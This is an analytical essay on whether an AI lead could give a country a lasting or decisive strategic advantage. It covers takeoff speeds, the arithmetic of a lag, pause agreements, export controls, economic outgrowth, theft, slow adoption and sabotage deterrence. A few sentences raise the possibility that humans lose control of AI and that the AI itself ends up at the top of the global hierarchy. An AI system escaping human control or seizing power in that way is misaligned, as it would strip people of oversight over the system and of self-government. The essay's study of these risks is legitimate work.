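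Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an actor's technology and other strengths are enough for "complete world domination". The United States did not have this even in the 1990s, when Russia and China could both deter an invasion with nuclear weapons. A country could therefore become the only pole through AI and still be far from a decisive strategic advantage.

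A state that had such an advantage and used it would end the international system as political scientists understand it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this as a move "from anarchy to hierarchy", which matches Monteiro's distinction between unipolarity and a hierarchy under a hegemon. They add that if humans lost control of the AI, the AI itself might end up at the top of the hierarchy. They also expect governments to disagree about who is ahead, because nobody can count AI as analysts count missiles. *AI World Order* (2025) expresses more doubt that AI will concentrate power, arguing that it strengthens big technology companies and authoritarian governments but also gives new tools to small non-state groups.

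Bostrom thought that a lead of months could be decisive if AI improved quickly enough. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, explains his three speeds of "takeoff", the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days. A rival a few months behind has no time to react to a fast takeoff, but several projects can stay close together during a slow one.

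In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. He also doubted that a company could get rich from AI and then take over, because a government would probably seize its assets first.

In reply to this kind of doubt, Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that gradual progress could be enough. A technological lead of about 30 years has sometimes let one state dominate others. If AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would be equivalent. The argument fails if secrets also leak ten times faster. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a key step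 in the argument was "importantly flawed", and published a revised version.

### The arithmetic of a lag

If two countries follow the same path and one is late, the leader's advantage at any moment is

advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

where the doubling time is how long the leader's capability takes to double. A six-month lag gives the leader an advantage of 2 if capability doubles every six months, and 64 if it doubles every month. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, puts current doubling times at 7 months for software and 5 months for cybersecurity. At those rates, a six-month lag is worth a factor of about 1.8 in software and 2.3 in cybersecurity.

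Faster progress makes the leader's advantage larger but does not make it last longer. The table shows how the advantage changes if the leader stops improving and the follower continues along the same path.

| Months since the leader stopped | Advantage if capability doubled every 6 months | Advantage if it doubled every month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 64 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 (none) | 1 (none) |

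The result is the same whether the leader pauses by choice, runs short of chips or reaches a limit that no method can pass. To keep a 64-fold advantage for a year, the leader would have to double its capability 12 more times, a 4,096-fold improvement. Progress that fast presumably reaches a limit before long, and the follower reaches the same limit six months later.

The table assumes that a follower takes exactly as long to catch up as it is behind, which may be wrong. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper on agreements to pause AI development, divides the follower's progress into its own research and what it copies. Copying closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to copy, so the follower slows down. It catches up after

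months to catch up = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress at the moment of the halt. If the follower copies about four fifths of its progress, u is about 4 and catching up takes about twice the lag, or 12 months for a lag of six.

The 12-month figure is an assumption, however. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find how much copying it implies. The model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on. In it, a follower six months behind but with as much computation as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

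Even a mutual pause does not fully preserve a lead, because both countries keep adding chips. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower could move if it secretly resumed research. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 if it resumed after one year and 5.7 after two. Each government therefore has less time to notice cheating and respond as the pause continues. With the assumed costs and benefits, the agreement stays worthwhile for both sides for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by contrast, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, with a pause that Gan puts at five years.

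### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI can help build better AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a country whose AI systems do AI research ten times as fast as people do, and so make a decade of progress in a year. A seven-month lead would then equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. They think the first country to reach this point might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely, which they call a "strategic monopoly".

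A lead could also grow before anyone else knows about it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing companies that use new AI systems internally before releasing them. The longer a company waits, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an early lead in AI could also speed up other technologies and quickly change the balance of power. It proposes building limits into AI chips so that governments can assure one another that this will not happen.

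AI that makes research ten times as fast does not by itself lengthen the follower's seven-month lag, because the follower gets the same speedup seven months after the leader. The lag grows only if the leader deprives the follower of something it needs, such as chips or methods to copy.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies and supports export controls, argues in *2028* (2026) that an American advantage in chips becomes an advantage in methods and eventually "a durable lead in AI itself". The paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic believes the United States may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes the loopholes in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models.

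The length is plausible. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computation as China's AI companies. If both countries had the same methods, and those methods needed a fifth as much computation each year as the year before, that gap would equal a lead of about 18 months. If they needed a tenth as much, the lead would be about 12 months. By the same calculation, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 2.6 times at the slower rate of improvement. Either Chinese companies have better access to chips than the controls are meant to allow or they gain a lot from copying, and Anthropic believes both are true.

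### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country's advantage from leading in AI could last after rivals catch up if it used its lead to build something that takes longer to copy. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way through economic growth alone.

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, so if two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

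Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. If one country starts at twice the size of another, its output approaches infinity in the time the smaller country's output takes to double. Real economies would hit physical limits long before that, and Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. But the model shows how a lead could widen on its own.

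Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow together as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by forming a single trading bloc. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

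Whether a lead of months is enough depends on how quickly the economy can grow. Davidson estimates that factories, machines and other physical capital might double in about a year once AI reaches human level. Suppose the American economy starts doubling every year, and the rest of the world does the same after a lag in which it doesn't grow. The table shows the share of world output the United States would then have.

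| Length of the lag | American share of world output |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 7 months | 33% |
| 12 months | 40% |
| 19 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 57% |

By this calculation, a lag of seven months is far too short, but one near the top of Anthropic's range would be long enough. The calculation favors the United States because it assumes that American factories start doubling at once and that other countries don't grow in the meantime. Once both economies double every year, their shares stay constant, though an economy with more than half of the total might start to pull away. If growth stops, it stops first in the United States and the other countries catch up, as in the table for capability.

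The leader would also have to keep others from copying its technology, which is the step Davidson is most uncertain about. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to manufacturers in countries such as Germany, whose workers could then build advanced robots there. Washington would have to forbid many such sales, which would cost American companies revenue and could send customers to Chinese competitors. The United States also depends on other countries for parts of its chip supply, including the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thinks a country might realistically accept the short-term economic losses from cutting off trade, but that blocking the spread of technology would take a large, well-coordinated effort. Washington might make that effort if, for instance, a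 small group seized power or the United States joined its allies to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

A single company would have an even harder time. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. To exceed the rest of the world's $400 trillion in that time, it would need to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled once a year, that would take almost nine years. Davidson later came to think much faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might improve its own software enormously before it started building factories.

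### Copying and theft

Followers already copy much of what leaders do, and some ways of copying are hard to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level scale of computer security whose highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that quick fixes could bring the companies to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A capable rival that could steal each new model would never fall far behind.

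They also question whether any single step in AI could be decisive. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's models, but it might not be able to defeat one whose AI is only one step behind. If dominance requires a lead of many steps, the follower has many chances to copy the leader's advances before the lead becomes decisive.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that theft of the leader's secrets will get harder. Once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the important secrets and no human spy will be able to get near them. Better AI should also improve the leader's defenses against hacking. Having AI do the research would stop leaks by people, but customers would still see what the models produce, and a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart. The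 same reader thinks a head start of years would certainly be enough to outgrow the rest of the world, and one of months might be, as long as nobody attacks or imposes a very strong embargo.

Falling costs are weaker evidence for a short lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against the "durable lead assumption", notes how cheap it has become to run an AI model. A million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost $20 in late 2022 and only 7 cents about two years later, a 280th of the earlier price. This shows how quickly an old ability becomes widely affordable. But computation gets cheaper for the leader too, and it can spend the savings on its next model.

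### Slow adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a lead in inventing AI may bring little power until people use it widely. He finds that a country gained a lasting economic advantage from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, when it spread the technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in much of science and in the chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity because it had many more engineers who could put new machines to use in ordinary factories.

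Ding and Allan Dafoe reached a similar conclusion about weapons in 2023. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize it, the history of earlier general-purpose technologies makes it rather unlikely that a country can quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. This fits Brooks and Wohlforth's finding that wealth now turns into military power slowly. If a new weapon takes ten years to reach the armed forces, a seven-month lead in the AI that helped design it hardly matters.

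Slow adoption could also make a lead last longer, since a rival cannot steal a trained workforce or a modernized industry the way it can steal a model. But China might be the one with that advantage. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care and government, rather than to build human-level AI first. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them more quickly.

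The best reply to Ding is that AI can do part of the work of adopting it. AI can rewrite a company's software or train its staff, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. Anthropic expects that a government could put new military abilities, such as finding software flaws, into use within weeks. That is believable for hacking, where the product is software, but much less so for ships and missiles, which still have to be built.

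### Energy and manufacturing

The United States has an advantage in chips, but China is ahead in other things that an AI-driven economy would need. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and makes more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. China also has more factories to build any better robots and drones that AI designs. Rendall and colleagues note the skeptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they affect the economy. They also cite James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal.

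American allies partly make up for this weakness. Japan, South Korea and Germany are strong in manufacturing, and a bloc that included them would have enough factories. However, the United States would have to share its technology with them, so the lead would belong to the bloc and last only as long as the bloc did. AI could also help the United States build factories faster, but the yearly doubling that Davidson considers plausible would already be far faster than any large economy has managed.

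### Threats of sabotage

A rival that fears permanent defeat might attack the leader's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already restrains both superpowers, and call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to gain control over the others, they expect its rivals would first sabotage its AI project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. They think each government knows this, so none tries to gain control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, maintains that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage.

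There are good reasons to doubt that governments would act in time. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, because the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. But in 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb.

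Sabotage under MAIM is also more likely to delay a decisive advantage than to rule it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better methods and chips would keep spreading even if nobody dared to build a huge data center, and that developers could eventually build systems more capable than today's best without one.

Sabotage meant to end a country's lead in AI could prolong it. The leader will usually have better AI for hacking, which it could use to slow the follower's projects. If both countries stopped their projects because they feared attack, the follower would stay behind until one of them started again.

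### Three paths

The table compares what each path requires.

| | Lost in months | Held for a decade | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | The leader stops or slows sharply | Continues for most of the decade, or pays off early in industry and weapons | Speeds up sharply while only one country can use it |
| Copying | Easy, and rivals have enough chips | Continues, but always late | Nearly stops |
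| Industry | Little has changed yet | The leader or its allies build faster than rivals | The leader controls most production or new resources |
| Rivals | Need only keep going | Do not sabotage the leader successfully | Cannot stop the leader by force |
| Politics | No special effort | The government keeps export controls in place for years | The leading state controls its companies and its AI, and never breaks up |

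Rivals will probably match any single ability within months, as they have since 2023. The United States would lose first place that quickly only if something stopped or slowed American progress, or if a Chinese company made a breakthrough of its own. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With the model's assumed numbers, that research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same level of ability, so the leader could slow down a great deal and stay in front. It could slow down much less if the follower had more chips.

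The United States could lead in AI for a decade by releasing better models every few months, without widening its lead over China, but it would need to keep its advantage in chips while China spends heavily on its own chip industry. Such a lead would not necessarily bring much power. It would bring more if the United States used its early access to expand its industry or modernize its armed forces before China could. Those gains could last for years after Chinese models caught up, just as the American military lead of the 1990s outlasted the Cold War budgets that paid for it. A decade would still be slightly shorter than the 11 years of unipolarity that people count when they date its end to the invasion of Iraq.

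A permanent lead requires the leader to stop others from ever catching up. It could do this by force if it had a decisive strategic advantage and was willing to use it. The United States never used its atomic monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb, though its own arsenal was small. Davidson describes a peaceful way, in which a country with 90 percent of world output claims a matching share of the solar system's energy and materials before others can get there. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. The country would keep its share even after all countries had reached the limits of technology and its technological lead was gone.

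This path depends on the most assumptions, and some of them conflict. The leading country has to develop AI very quickly, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that haste makes humans more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country has the advantage. The leading country also has to remain a single state. Davidson points out that if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a strong government, a shared ideology or binding commitments enforced by AI could prevent such a split, though a strong government and an official ideology did not stop the Soviet Union's own republics from dissolving it.
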